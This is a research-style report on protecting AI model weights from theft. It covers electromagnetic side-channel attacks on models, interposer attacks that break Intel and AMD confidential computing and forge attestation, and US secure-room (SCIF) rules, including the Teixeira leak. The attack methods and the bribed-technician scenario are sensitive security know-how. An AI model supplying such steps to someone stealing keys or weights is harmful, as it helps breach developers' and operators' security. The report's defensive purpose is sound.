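The researchers made 120,750 recordings of the model producing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", and trained an image-recognition network on most of them. It identified the word in 97.2 per cent of the remaining recordings. A second network estimated the model's internal state, 2,048 numbers, just before the model picks a word, and then ranked all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary by how well they fitted that state. For words absent from its training, the best version put the right token among the top 100 in 67 per cent of cases, but never in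 the top five. An eavesdropper could perhaps use these rankings to guess the subject of a conversation, but could not read the conversation itself.

The internal state also depends on the prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues used it to reconstruct prompts and got the sensitive word right in 88.7 per cent of 1,024 tests. But every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word, so we learn little about how well the attack would work on real questions. They also fixed the processor's speed and had the device signal when to start each recording. They used an ordinary processor, without a GPU's thousands of parallel threads.

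Translating the internal state into words also requires part of the model's weights, which are public for Llama but not for a secret model. A thief without those weights could still try the fixed-list attack, for instance by sending prompts as a customer and recording the server's radio emissions while it answers.

### Why weights are harder to extract than keys

Correlation analysis comes from attacks on encryption, and it works much better on encryption than on models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested the method in simulations with no measurement noise. Several of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken. The table shows how many noise-free recordings it took to recover an encryption key, or a copy of an image network that was as accurate as the original.

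| Target | Layers | Secret values | Perfect recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

Wrong guesses at an encryption key are easy to reject because even a slightly wrong key gives a completely different result. Wrong guesses at a neural network's weights are harder to reject because two almost equal weights give almost equal results, which rounding often makes identical. For example, a common 16-bit format can only represent numbers about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If the running total is 8, adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot tell which weight the chip used. The problem gets worse as the chip adds more products, because running totals tend to grow.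 In the simulations, the right weight and its nearest neighbour gave the same total about half the time at the second weight in a sum, and almost always by the end of a long sum.

Later layers are also harder to recover, because correlation analysis depends on varied data and the data vary less in those layers. A network that recognises cats, for example, gradually discards everything in a picture that has nothing to do with cats. In VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 recordings for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

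Qaiss and colleagues then added enough noise to reproduce BarraCUDA's results. The simulated attack recovered 86 per cent of the weights in EfficientNet's first layer and 76 per cent in the second when the weights were random and the attacker was given the correct earlier values at every step. When the network was trained and the attacker had to rely on their own earlier estimates, including wrong ones, the attack recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer and 1.74 per cent of the second from 12.24 million recordings. BarraCUDA's success therefore seems to have depended partly on conditions that a thief would not have.

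A thief does not need exact weights to make a working copy, and recovering even a few layers reduces the data needed to train the rest. The rounding problem may also be milder in the newest models than in the simulations, which used only 16-bit numbers, including for the running totals. The RTX 4090 in the Kraken test kept its totals in 32 bits, which loses less to rounding. Recent models such as Kimi K3 store their weights in about half a byte each, and a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Qaiss and colleagues left integer formats for future work. The problem of depth probably remains, since large language models have many more layers than ResNet-18.

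### From the laboratory bench to a data centre

A data centre differs from these experiments in several ways, most of which make an attack harder.

| | In the experiments | In an AI data centre | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One | A model spread over several accelerators, with many more nearby | More probes and more interference |
| Batching | One input, or one repeated up to 128 times | Requests from different customers processed together | Other customers' data act as noise |
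| Number format | 8 or 16 bits | Often 4 or 8 bits | Fewer values per weight, but each total may combine several weights |
| Cooling | Open to the air, or removed for the probe | Often a metal plate with liquid flowing through it | Hard to get a probe close without stopping the machine |
| Inputs | Known and sometimes chosen | Known only for the attacker's own requests | Hard to predict the leakage |
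| Architecture | Known | Often secret | The attacker has to work it out first |

The Jetson Nano's GPU has a single processing block, whereas NVIDIA's H100 data centre chip has 132. Horváth and colleagues think an attacker could cover a large GPU with several probes, at a higher cost. They also found that the attack needed about 500,000 recordings with a batch of 16, compared with an average of 300,000, so batching alone is not much of a defence. A large batch might help an attacker who knows all the inputs, because the chip uses each weight more often. In a commercial service, though, most of the inputs come from other users, so the attacker would not normally know them.

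BarraCUDA's analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, and if later layers were no harder than the first two, analysing a trillion-parameter model would take roughly 11 million years on one machine, or 114 years on 100,000 machines. A thousandfold speedup would reduce the time on 100,000 machines to six weeks. Such a speedup is conceivable, since an 8-bit weight has 256 possible values instead of 35,000. Computing time alone therefore does not rule out an attack by a state, although an attacker with that many machines might prefer to train their own model.

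The assumption that later layers are no harder to read matters more. If the number of perfect recordings needed instead doubled with each layer, roughly as in VGG-11, it would grow from 500 at the second layer to about 137 trillion at the 40th. At a thousand recordings per second, this would take more than 4,000 years, even without noise. Both estimates extrapolate a long way from small image networks, and a new method could make either obsolete.

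The recordings also take up a lot of storage. BarraCUDA's recordings of one EfficientNet layer, which has 864 weights, contained 400,000 samples each. At one byte per sample, 20 million recordings fill 8 terabytes, eight times the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

### Which secrets are at realistic risk

Encryption keys are the best target for this kind of attack because they are short and well suited to correlation analysis. In practice, an attacker needs far more than ten recordings, because measurements are noisy and some security chips have countermeasures. But academics have already extracted keys from outside the room where the device was.

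A model's architecture is also at risk, because coarse patterns are enough to reveal it. Each layer leaves a visible block in a recording. The attacker may not need a probe. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such attacks, describes one that recovered the sizes of a network's layers from delays when a shared GPU switched between users. An attacker could therefore rent time on the same machine, if the owner shares it. This leakage would not reveal how the developer trained the model, which is another algorithmic secret.

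Prompts and outputs are most at risk on small devices that outsiders can touch, such as one running a medical assistant in a clinic, and when the eavesdropper is listening for a few known words. In a data centre, many customers' requests overlap on the same chips, and no published experiment has separated them.

Fine-tuned weights are a plausible target for someone who owns the device and can measure it for weeks, though nobody has demonstrated stealing a complete set. There is no evidence that anyone could extract a frontier model's full weights from its emissions. A developer worried about weight theft has more reason to spend money on guarding keys, drives and networks than on blocking emissions.

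Metal shielding, already used in government secure rooms, would stop reception from a distance but does much less against someone who can open the case. Software can perform the multiplications in a random order or mix random numbers into them, which makes the leakage harder to interpret but slows the model down. A data centre can rely mostly on keeping people away from the chips. A company that sells its model inside a camera or a robot gives every buyer unlimited time with the hardware, so it has more reason to accept the slower software.

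## Opening the server: physical attacks on confidential computing

An AI developer that rents servers has to trust the company that runs them. Confidential computing is meant to reduce that need for trust by encrypting and isolating data while it is in use, so that the operator can't read the model's weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke these protections on Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. The researchers had to open the server to do this, and the chip makers say their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks.

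### What the customer buys

Cloud companies run their customers' software in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one server. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages these machines, can normally read everything in their memory. Confidential computing prevents this access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel.

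Intel sells two versions of confidential computing, SGX for parts of a program and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, also protects whole virtual machines. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The processor also provides attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs, which the customer can check remotely.

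*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how NVIDIA extends this to its accelerators. The hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the accelerator, and the links between accelerators. The customer checks an attestation from each of the Intel processor and the NVIDIA accelerator. A developer could therefore send encrypted weights to a server and release the key only after both checks succeed.

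When several customers share a Blackwell server, the operator's software controls the switches that connect the accelerators. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the checks don't yet let a customer verify that software or how it routes the data. Encryption should still keep misrouted data unreadable, so this gap in verification is not a demonstrated way to steal data.

### Learning from repetition

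The memory encryption in these servers is deterministic, which means that the result depends on only three things:

encrypted data = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone watching the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, can't read the data directly but can tell when it repeats. For example, a program might store a series of yes-or-no answers at one address, which the watcher sees as the encrypted values A, A, B, A. Once the watcher learns that the first answer was yes, they know the others were yes, no and yes. If the data can take more than two values, they can build up a dictionary that matches each encrypted value to its meaning.

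Encryption and signing keys are good targets for this. Software that uses a key often looks up precalculated values in a small table. If the table has 16 entries, each lookup the watcher recognises reveals four bits, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. In some signature schemes, anyone who learns the one-time secret number behind a single signature can calculate the signing key. In *Poster* (2026), a summary of the TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting an Intel key by watching one signing operation.

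A dictionary would be of little use against model weights. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and 16 one-byte weights have 2^128 possible combinations, too many to list. As with radio emissions, a thief has more reason to go after the key.

An earlier Intel design for PCs changed the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up this protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A server needs the higher limit to hold a large model.

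The newer design also lacks freshness, the ability to tell whether data in memory is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the design to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old one still looks valid.

### Four attacks on server memory

In all four attacks, the researchers put a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. An attacker also needs control of the server's software, which a dishonest operator already has.

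| | Battering RAM (2025) | WireTap (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory generation | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Up to $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| What the board does | Redirects memory access | Listens | Listens | Discards new data |
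| Main result | Reading and changing protected memory | Access to attestation keys | Attestation and signing keys | Reading protected memory, forging attestation |

The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. On Intel hardware, both attacks targeted third-generation Xeon server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the platforms relevant to the later TEE.fail attack.

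In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked a fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 with second-hand equipment costing about $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. On RAND's scale, the higher figure would require a crime syndicate's budget, while a hobbyist could afford the lower one but would still need physical access to a server.

Researchers extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor whose official status was fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false attestations for any machine. They also extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5, which has a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone reading the memory bus.

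Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all shared one master key, and obtained that key by breaking into a single computer. An AI developer that uses the same key for the weights on every inference server takes a similar risk. Encrypting each server's copy with a different key would at least prevent a key stolen from one server from decrypting backups and other servers' copies.

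DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, was the first attack to tamper with DDR5 memory rather than just eavesdrop on it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to turn on debug mode in someone else's protected virtual machine, with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt. They could then copy its memory in readable form and put everything back without the victim noticing. They also got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one. The parts for the attack cost $159, excluding development and labour.

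None of the four teams stole a model's weights. An accelerator's memory usually sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. The attacks threaten weights through the server's CPU, which handles the keys and checks who may receive them.

### The accelerator in another building

TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. This let them pass the check while running a language model's chat program without any protection.

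The accelerator's statement was genuine, but it proved only that a real NVIDIA chip was running in confidential mode somewhere. The customer relied on the processor's statement, which the researchers had forged, to know that the chip belonged to this server.

Forged attestation matters more to an AI developer than a leak of a few bits from memory. If the developer's system sends the model key to any machine that passes attestation, a forger can get the key by requesting it. The forger may not need to enter the developer's data centre, because they can buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key in their own workshop and use that key to impersonate a customer's trusted machine.

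The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of machines it knows. A forger would then need the key from a listed processor, so security again depends on controlling who can enter the building. Intel (2025) notes that platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related remedy, in which an organisation vouches for particular machines.

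Attestation can also mislead when nobody has stolen a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

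### Outside the threat model

AMD says it plans no mitigations for the two 2025 attacks on SEV-SNP, because its published threat model excludes such attacks. It announced this in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, on Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail. Intel also calls such attacks out of scope. It declined to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM, and points out that it stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

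This is a reasonable position for many customers. A company that worries about hackers taking over the hypervisor, or about other tenants on the same server, still gets useful protection. It can rely on a data center operator it trusts for physical security. Few products remain secure once an expert can open them and work on the hardware, and protecting against that would make every server slower or more expensive.

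Confidential computing offers much less protection to a customer who bought it to guard against the operator. The operator decides who may open the rack and also controls the hypervisor, so it has both kinds of access that these attacks require. A government can also order an honest operator to cooperate. The protection lasts only as long as the operator limits itself to software attacks, and a customer who doesn't trust the operator has little reason to assume it will.

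Descriptions of the products do not always make this limit clear. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists the replay of old data among the tampering the hardware detects, so a buyer who read only that description would expect DDRop to fail. Intel, however, writes that its memory encryption has "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical capabilities.

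The vendors treat software attacks differently from physical ones, even when the damage is similar. AMD assigned a CVE to *SKYFALL*, in which privileged software reads data from protected virtual machines. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge attestation without anyone opening the server. A dishonest operator would presumably try this kind of attack first, because an inspector would find no added circuit board.

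Confidential computing is therefore worth having in a data centre the developer already trusts, as an extra obstacle for remote hackers. It does not by itself justify putting valuable weights in a building run by someone who may want to steal them.

### A technician with an hour at the rack

Suppose a memory module fails in an inference server in a rented data hall, and the operator sends a contractor to replace it. Someone has bribed the contractor, but the operator is honest and the developer keeps its weights encrypted on disk.

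If the contractor is alone, an hour is probably enough. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board takes minutes to install, and the repair explains why the server is off. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. But the contractor also needs control of the hypervisor and the server's startup software, which a dishonest operator would already have. To get that control, the thief must have hacked the operator or found a second accomplice.

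The equipment for TEE.fail is less suited to this visit. It is bulky, must slow the memory down to work, and has to stay connected while it records memory traffic. A thief with this equipment would do better to buy a server and attack it at home, unless the developer accepts only processors on an approved list.

An escort makes bulky equipment almost impossible to use, but may miss a small board next to a memory module. The contractor could also bring an altered replacement module. The escort should therefore have a photograph of the server's normal interior, and the replacement module should come from stock the developer has inspected. These precautions could still fail if the escort takes a phone call and leaves the contractor unwatched for ten minutes.

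Random inspections afterwards would find the board slowly. If staff open a random 5 per cent of the servers each month, they have about a 26 per cent chance of opening the altered one within six months (1 − 0.95^6). It is more effective to inspect every server after somebody has opened it and to withhold the model key until the inspection is finished. Repeating the remote attestation cannot replace the inspection, because DDRop forges the attestation. Hardware in large clusters fails often, so servers are opened often for repairs and inspecting them takes up staff time.

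If the weights were stored unencrypted on a drive, the contractor could copy the drive instead of attacking memory encryption. Such attacks become attractive only after a developer has blocked the easier ways to steal the weights.

### Which remedies exist

| Remedy | Available in products? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, on NVIDIA Blackwell | Proof of how the operator has set up the switches |
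| Stronger integrity checks on memory | Yes, on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors | Freshness |
| Encryption that changes with every write | Only in Intel's discontinued PC design | A version for large server memory |
| Accelerators independent of the host | In research | A commercial product |
| Chips that detect tampering | AMD has announced embedded chips | Data centre accelerators |

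Intel recommends the stronger integrity checks against attacks that redirect memory access, such as Battering RAM. These checks also stop DDRop from turning on debug mode in another customer's virtual machine. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled.

An accelerator that didn't rely on the ordinary processor for security would help more, because all four attacks target that processor and its memory modules. If only the accelerator could decrypt the weights and check the software, someone who compromised the processor would get only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues call for such hardware in their draft and note that Blackwell still depends on the processor for memory isolation and code verification. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes this dependence.

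Tamper detection is further away for AI servers. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced Versal chips with a protective layer bonded to the back, which will not start if someone damages or removes the layer. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a copy of the press release, puts the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. The chips are for embedded uses such as defence systems and network equipment. The layer protects the silicon, so it would not by itself stop someone tapping the wires to a separate memory module.

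*TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. A fix in new processors would also not protect servers already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update, so their owners would have to replace them.

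## How government secure rooms work, and how secrets have left them

Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so the building has to stop them. The US government publishes detailed rules for such buildings. It keeps its most closely held intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information, in accredited rooms or whole buildings called SCIFs. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) says that most secure areas look like ordinary offices apart from heavy doors, strange locks and a lack of phones. In the best-documented recent leak from a SCIF, airman Jack Teixeira carried secrets out on paper.

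### Who approves a SCIF

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705, allows staff to discuss, use or store this intelligence only in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency grants accreditation and can delegate the decision to an accrediting official. That official cannot also grant waivers, and so cannot excuse defects in the rooms they accredit. An agency needs a waiver even to exceed the directive's security requirements, which discourages it from spending more than the threat justifies.

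A company that wants to build a SCIF needs an accrediting official to sponsor the project from the planning stage, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). An AI developer with no classified work could build a room the same way but would have to judge the result itself, as Thiergart and colleagues propose in their draft for AI facilities.

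There is a precedent for this at a lower level of secrecy. Since January 2026, defence contractors have been able to approve their own "open storage areas" for less sensitive secrets if they follow a government agency's procedures (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

### A shell without gaps

The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). A SCIF's perimeter includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, doors and windows. The walls continue above any false ceiling and below any raised floor, where an intruder could otherwise climb through unseen. Builders finish and paint the walls over their full height so that a hole leaves a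 visible mark.

The suggested standard wall is only three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing material inside. Some SCIFs add metal mesh or plywood. A determined person with tools could get through either kind of wall, but would make noise and leave a trace.

A SCIF where people discuss secrets needs a sound rating of at least 45, meaning its walls reduce sound by roughly 45 decibels, to about a thirty-thousandth of its original power. Someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video calls need a rating of 50. If the walls don't meet the required rating, staff can play noise through speakers near doors, windows and ducts.

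These ratings apply to the unaided ear. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that its acoustic rules are not meant to stop deliberate interception with equipment. Fisher's description of a properly built SCIF as "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques" is therefore too strong.

Each SCIF has one main entrance, with an approved combination lock for when the room is empty. While people are working inside, either a colleague recognises everyone who enters or an automatic system checks two of a badge, a code and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The system may admit no more than one unauthorised person in 10,000 and turn away no more than one authorised person in 1,000. If 300 researchers each came in four times a day, a system that just met the second limit would wrongly turn someone away about once a day.

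Pipes, cables and air ducts make holes in the shell, so designers keep these openings to a minimum. An air opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of an A4 sheet, generally needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. An inspection hatch lets staff check that the bars are still there.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Staff lock all secret material in approved safes when they leave a closed-storage SCIF, but may leave it out in an open-storage one. Guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm at a closed-storage SCIF and five at an open-storage one. They can have 15 minutes for open storage too if the site has other layers of protection, such as a fence with a controlled gate or alarmed offices around the SCIF, because these should detect an intruder earlier.

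Running servers can't go into a safe at night, so an AI data hall is closer to open storage. A compressed trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes. An intruder who could copy one gigabyte per second would get 300 gigabytes in five minutes and 900 in 15. Guards who arrived after five minutes would interrupt the copying, but guards who took the full 15 would be too late unless an outer alarm had warned them. Pulling out the drives might be faster than copying them, so the developer also needs to encrypt them.

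Installers test the motion sensors by walking four steps at a time, and the alarm has to go off in at least three of every four trials. If misses are independent, a sensor that barely passes would miss someone walking 20 steps about once in a thousand times. If an alarm zone produces more than one false alarm in 30 days, somebody has to investigate the cause. This rule matters because guards who answer false alarms every night will soon respond more slowly.

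### Keeping signals inside

Security engineers call equipment that handles readable secrets "red" and other equipment "black". They keep the two apart because a signal in a red cable can create a weaker copy of itself in a phone line or power cable beside it, which may carry it out of the building. Metal pipes can also carry signals out, so engineers ground them or insert a section that doesn't conduct electricity.

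The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants telecommunications cables to enter a SCIF through a single opening where possible, and wants each cable labeled. Staff remove unused wires, or strip, bundle and ground them. Unencrypted cables carrying intelligence between SCIFs must run through a protected distribution system, typically a sealed metal conduit that guards or alarms can monitor.

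Shielding against radio emissions is part of TEMPEST, the control of compromising emissions. A certified specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and decides whether it needs shielding, based on how strong the signals would be at the edge of the area that the owner controls. Radio power falls with the square of distance once the receiver is far enough away, so a receiver ten times farther away picks up a hundredth of the power. A SCIF in the middle of a military base may therefore need less shielding than one that shares a wall with another company.

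If the specialist asks for shielding, builders line the room, including its doors, with metal or foil. A power cable passing through the metal can still carry signals out, so it needs a filter that lets through the slow alternation of mains electricity and blocks faster variations. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) also lists shielded cables and optical fibre, which carries light instead of electricity.

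Britain is tightening its approach too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Introduction of Emanation Protection Policy* (2025) applies to all suppliers on ministry contracts and covers sound and magnetic fields as well as radio signals.

### Bug sweeps, visitors and repairs

Only US government or government-sponsored teams may sweep a SCIF for bugs. A private AI company would have to hire its own specialists, who may not know the methods that intelligence agencies keep secret. Officials also review each SCIF's general security at least every five years, and the SCIF's own security officer inspects it every year.

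A bug is easier to hide in a building before the walls are closed. In the 1980s, the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. When the government builds SCIFs abroad, cleared guards now search workers and deliveries, and specially trained technicians watch workers who have no clearance. The rules for construction inside the United States are looser, but they still require a security plan before the contract is awarded.

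Every visitor shows government-issued identification and is entered in a log, which the security officer keeps for two years. Someone with clearance has to watch uncleared visitors at all times, and lights or signs warn everyone else to hide their work. The number of visitors per escort isn't fixed. People who install or repair telecommunications equipment need clearance or an escort who understands the technology. Firefighters and paramedics go in immediately, with escorts if practical.

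### Phones, watches and hearing aids

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center divides portable electronic devices into three risk classes. The rules for SCIFs inside the United States are roughly as follows.

| Risk | Examples | When a device may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Calculators, radios and pagers that only receive | The accrediting official may allow it as it is |
| Medium | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets, devices with microphones that someone can physically disable | After measures that reduce the risk to low |
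| High | Smartphones, cameras, devices with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | If the government or a contractor owns it, for official business, after measures that reduce the risk to low |

Employees therefore have to leave their own smartphones outside, along with ordinary smartwatches and fitness bands, which are in the high-risk class because they have Bluetooth. Overseas, the rules prohibit all personal devices and allow official ones only by exception or if the risk is low.

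Medical devices go through a separate approval process that has to comply with disability law. An official reviews the security risks of each device, such as a hearing aid that connects to a phone. One agency's approval of a device does not bind another, so an employee with a glucose monitor may need new approval to work in a different building. INSA, an industry association for intelligence work, has asked the government to standardise these decisions for medical and fitness devices.

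Enforcement depends heavily on trust. SCIFs typically have a sign and phone lockers by the door, and staff have to remember whether they are carrying a device. Guards may search people and bags. Agencies that allow riskier devices have to train the users every year and make them agree that the government may seize and examine the device. The 2021 specifications make phone detectors optional.

### How Jack Teixeira took the documents out

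Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. He had held a top-secret clearance since 2021. He needed access to the network to keep it running, and that access also let him open intelligence reports unrelated to his job. Prosecutors said he viewed hundreds of classified documents.

In 2022 Teixeira began posting secrets on Discord, a chat platform popular with video gamers. At first he typed out text from the documents, and later he posted photographs of printed pages. According to the affidavit for his arrest, a member of his chat group told the FBI that Teixeira was afraid someone would catch him copying text at work, so he took the documents home and photographed them there. If that is right, he didn't need to bring a phone into the SCIF.

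In September 2022, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence and putting them in his pocket, and a supervisor told him to stop taking notes. In October, after he asked unusually specific questions at a briefing, supervisors ordered him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his work. In January 2023, a colleague saw him looking into unrelated intelligence again. The leak ended only after the documents spread across the internet and newspapers reported on them in April. The FBI arrested him on 13 April, about seven months after the first warning.

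The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that the leak would probably have ended months earlier if any of them had come forward. Three people worked the night shift, mostly answering phones and checking the air conditioning, and one of them could be alone for hours. Printing required no approval, and nobody monitored it.

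Teixeira broke the rules against reading secrets he didn't need for his work and taking secrets home. His supervisors broke the rules on reporting security incidents. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the commander of Teixeira's wing. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six charges in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review within days of Teixeira's arrest. After it, he told the department to tighten its control of top-secret documents, set up an office to deal with insider threats and plan for phone detectors in all its SCIFs. The detectors probably would not have stopped Teixeira if he photographed the pages at home. Tighter document control fits his case better, since somebody would have had to ask why a network technician was printing intelligence reports.

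The walls, locks and alarms didn't stop Teixeira, because he was authorized to be in the building. The same was true of Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst who worked in a SCIF in Iraq. Manning told a court-martial in 2013 about copying hundreds of thousands of military reports onto a CD there and taking it out. A terabyte of model weights would fill more than 1,400 CDs but fits on one modern portable drive.

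Random searches at the exit would make repeated thefts riskier. If guards search one in 20 people who leave, someone who carries out papers on 40 days has an 87 per cent chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.95^40). A search might still miss a few folded pages under a shirt. Preventing people from printing or copying the material would be more effective.

AI developers also have administrators who, like Teixeira, need to keep machines running but don't need to read what is on them. A developer can give these staff tools to restart servers and replace parts without letting them open the weights or research files. The developer also needs colleagues to report odd behaviour early, which they are more likely to do if the first response is a conversation and a temporary loss of access, rather than an investigation that could end someone's career.

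### What a SCIF costs, in money and time

A SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space, according to Fisher. Adapting an old one can cost more than rebuilding it, because shielding has to go into the walls and ceilings. Stolley and colleagues advise landlords to check whether their buildings can take the changes.

Stolley and colleagues report that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, and an industry representative gave the same range at the March 2026 committee meeting, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's record. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives a range of 12 to 24 months "or longer" for planning, construction and accreditation combined. These figures are consistent only if much of the paperwork is done during construction. An AI developer that builds to the same specifications without seeking accreditation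 could finish sooner.

The rules are changing. Fisher reports that in January 2025 the director of national intelligence gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet the current requirements. But on 4 May 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for contractors to submit compliance plans, and Cushman & Wakefield say there is no longer a uniform deadline. Stolley and colleagues write that the government updated ICD 705 in 2025, which they call the largest update to SCIF standards since 2010. That is hard to reconcile with Cushman & Wakefield's account, in which the 2021 specifications were still in force in June 2026 and a revision was pending.

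At the same committee meeting, the industry representative complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was rating almost every situation as high risk, which would force companies to pay for unnecessary changes. The companies he represented had a financial interest in lower ratings, but a tool that gives every building the same rating would not help anyone decide which ones to shield.

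### From a room to a data centre

A SCIF suits an AI developer's research office better than its data centre. A room where a few dozen people discuss training methods needs much the same protection as one used to discuss classified intelligence. The rules allow an entire building to be a SCIF, and the National Security Agency runs a large data centre in Utah that presumably meets them. But several assumptions behind a secure room don't hold for a building that draws hundreds of megawatts.

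| | SCIF for dozens of people | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Enters at a single point, through a filter | Often arrives by several routes so that one failure doesn't stop the machines |
| Cooling | A few ducts, with bars across the larger ones | Enormous flows of air or water |
| Repairs | Occasional visits, with an escort | Several every day |
| Suppliers | A few contractors | Separate firms for chips, networks, power, cooling and fire protection |
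| Construction | Ends before secret work begins | May continue next to halls already in use |

Nearly all the electricity that goes into the computers becomes heat, which has to leave the building. The airflow needed to remove it is

airflow = heat ÷ (density of air × specific heat × temperature rise)

For 200 megawatts and a rise of 10 °C, the required airflow is about 16,700 cubic metres per second. If the air moves at 2.5 metres per second, the openings need a total area of about 6,700 square metres, almost as much as a football pitch. That is more than 100,000 times the size at which a SCIF's air duct normally needs bars. The builders could cover the openings with metal honeycomb, which lets air through and blocks many radio signals, but this would be expensive over such a large area and would slow the air down.

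Water carries far more heat than air. With the same temperature rise, water flowing at two metres per second could remove all the heat through pipes with a total cross-section of about 2.4 square metres, plus the same area for the return flow. A liquid-cooled hall can therefore have much smaller openings, with its cooling towers outside the secure perimeter. The metal pipes would still need grounding or non-conducting sections where they pass through the shielding.

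Even a large site can escort technicians during repairs. If a site has 100,000 accelerators and 5 per cent of them need a repair each year, technicians make about 14 repairs a day. At two hours per repair, that requires roughly 27 hours of escort time a day, which three or four people can provide. Other equipment would add to this, but the cost is still small for a site worth billions of dollars. Finding escorts who understand servers and stay alert through hours of routine work is harder than paying for them.

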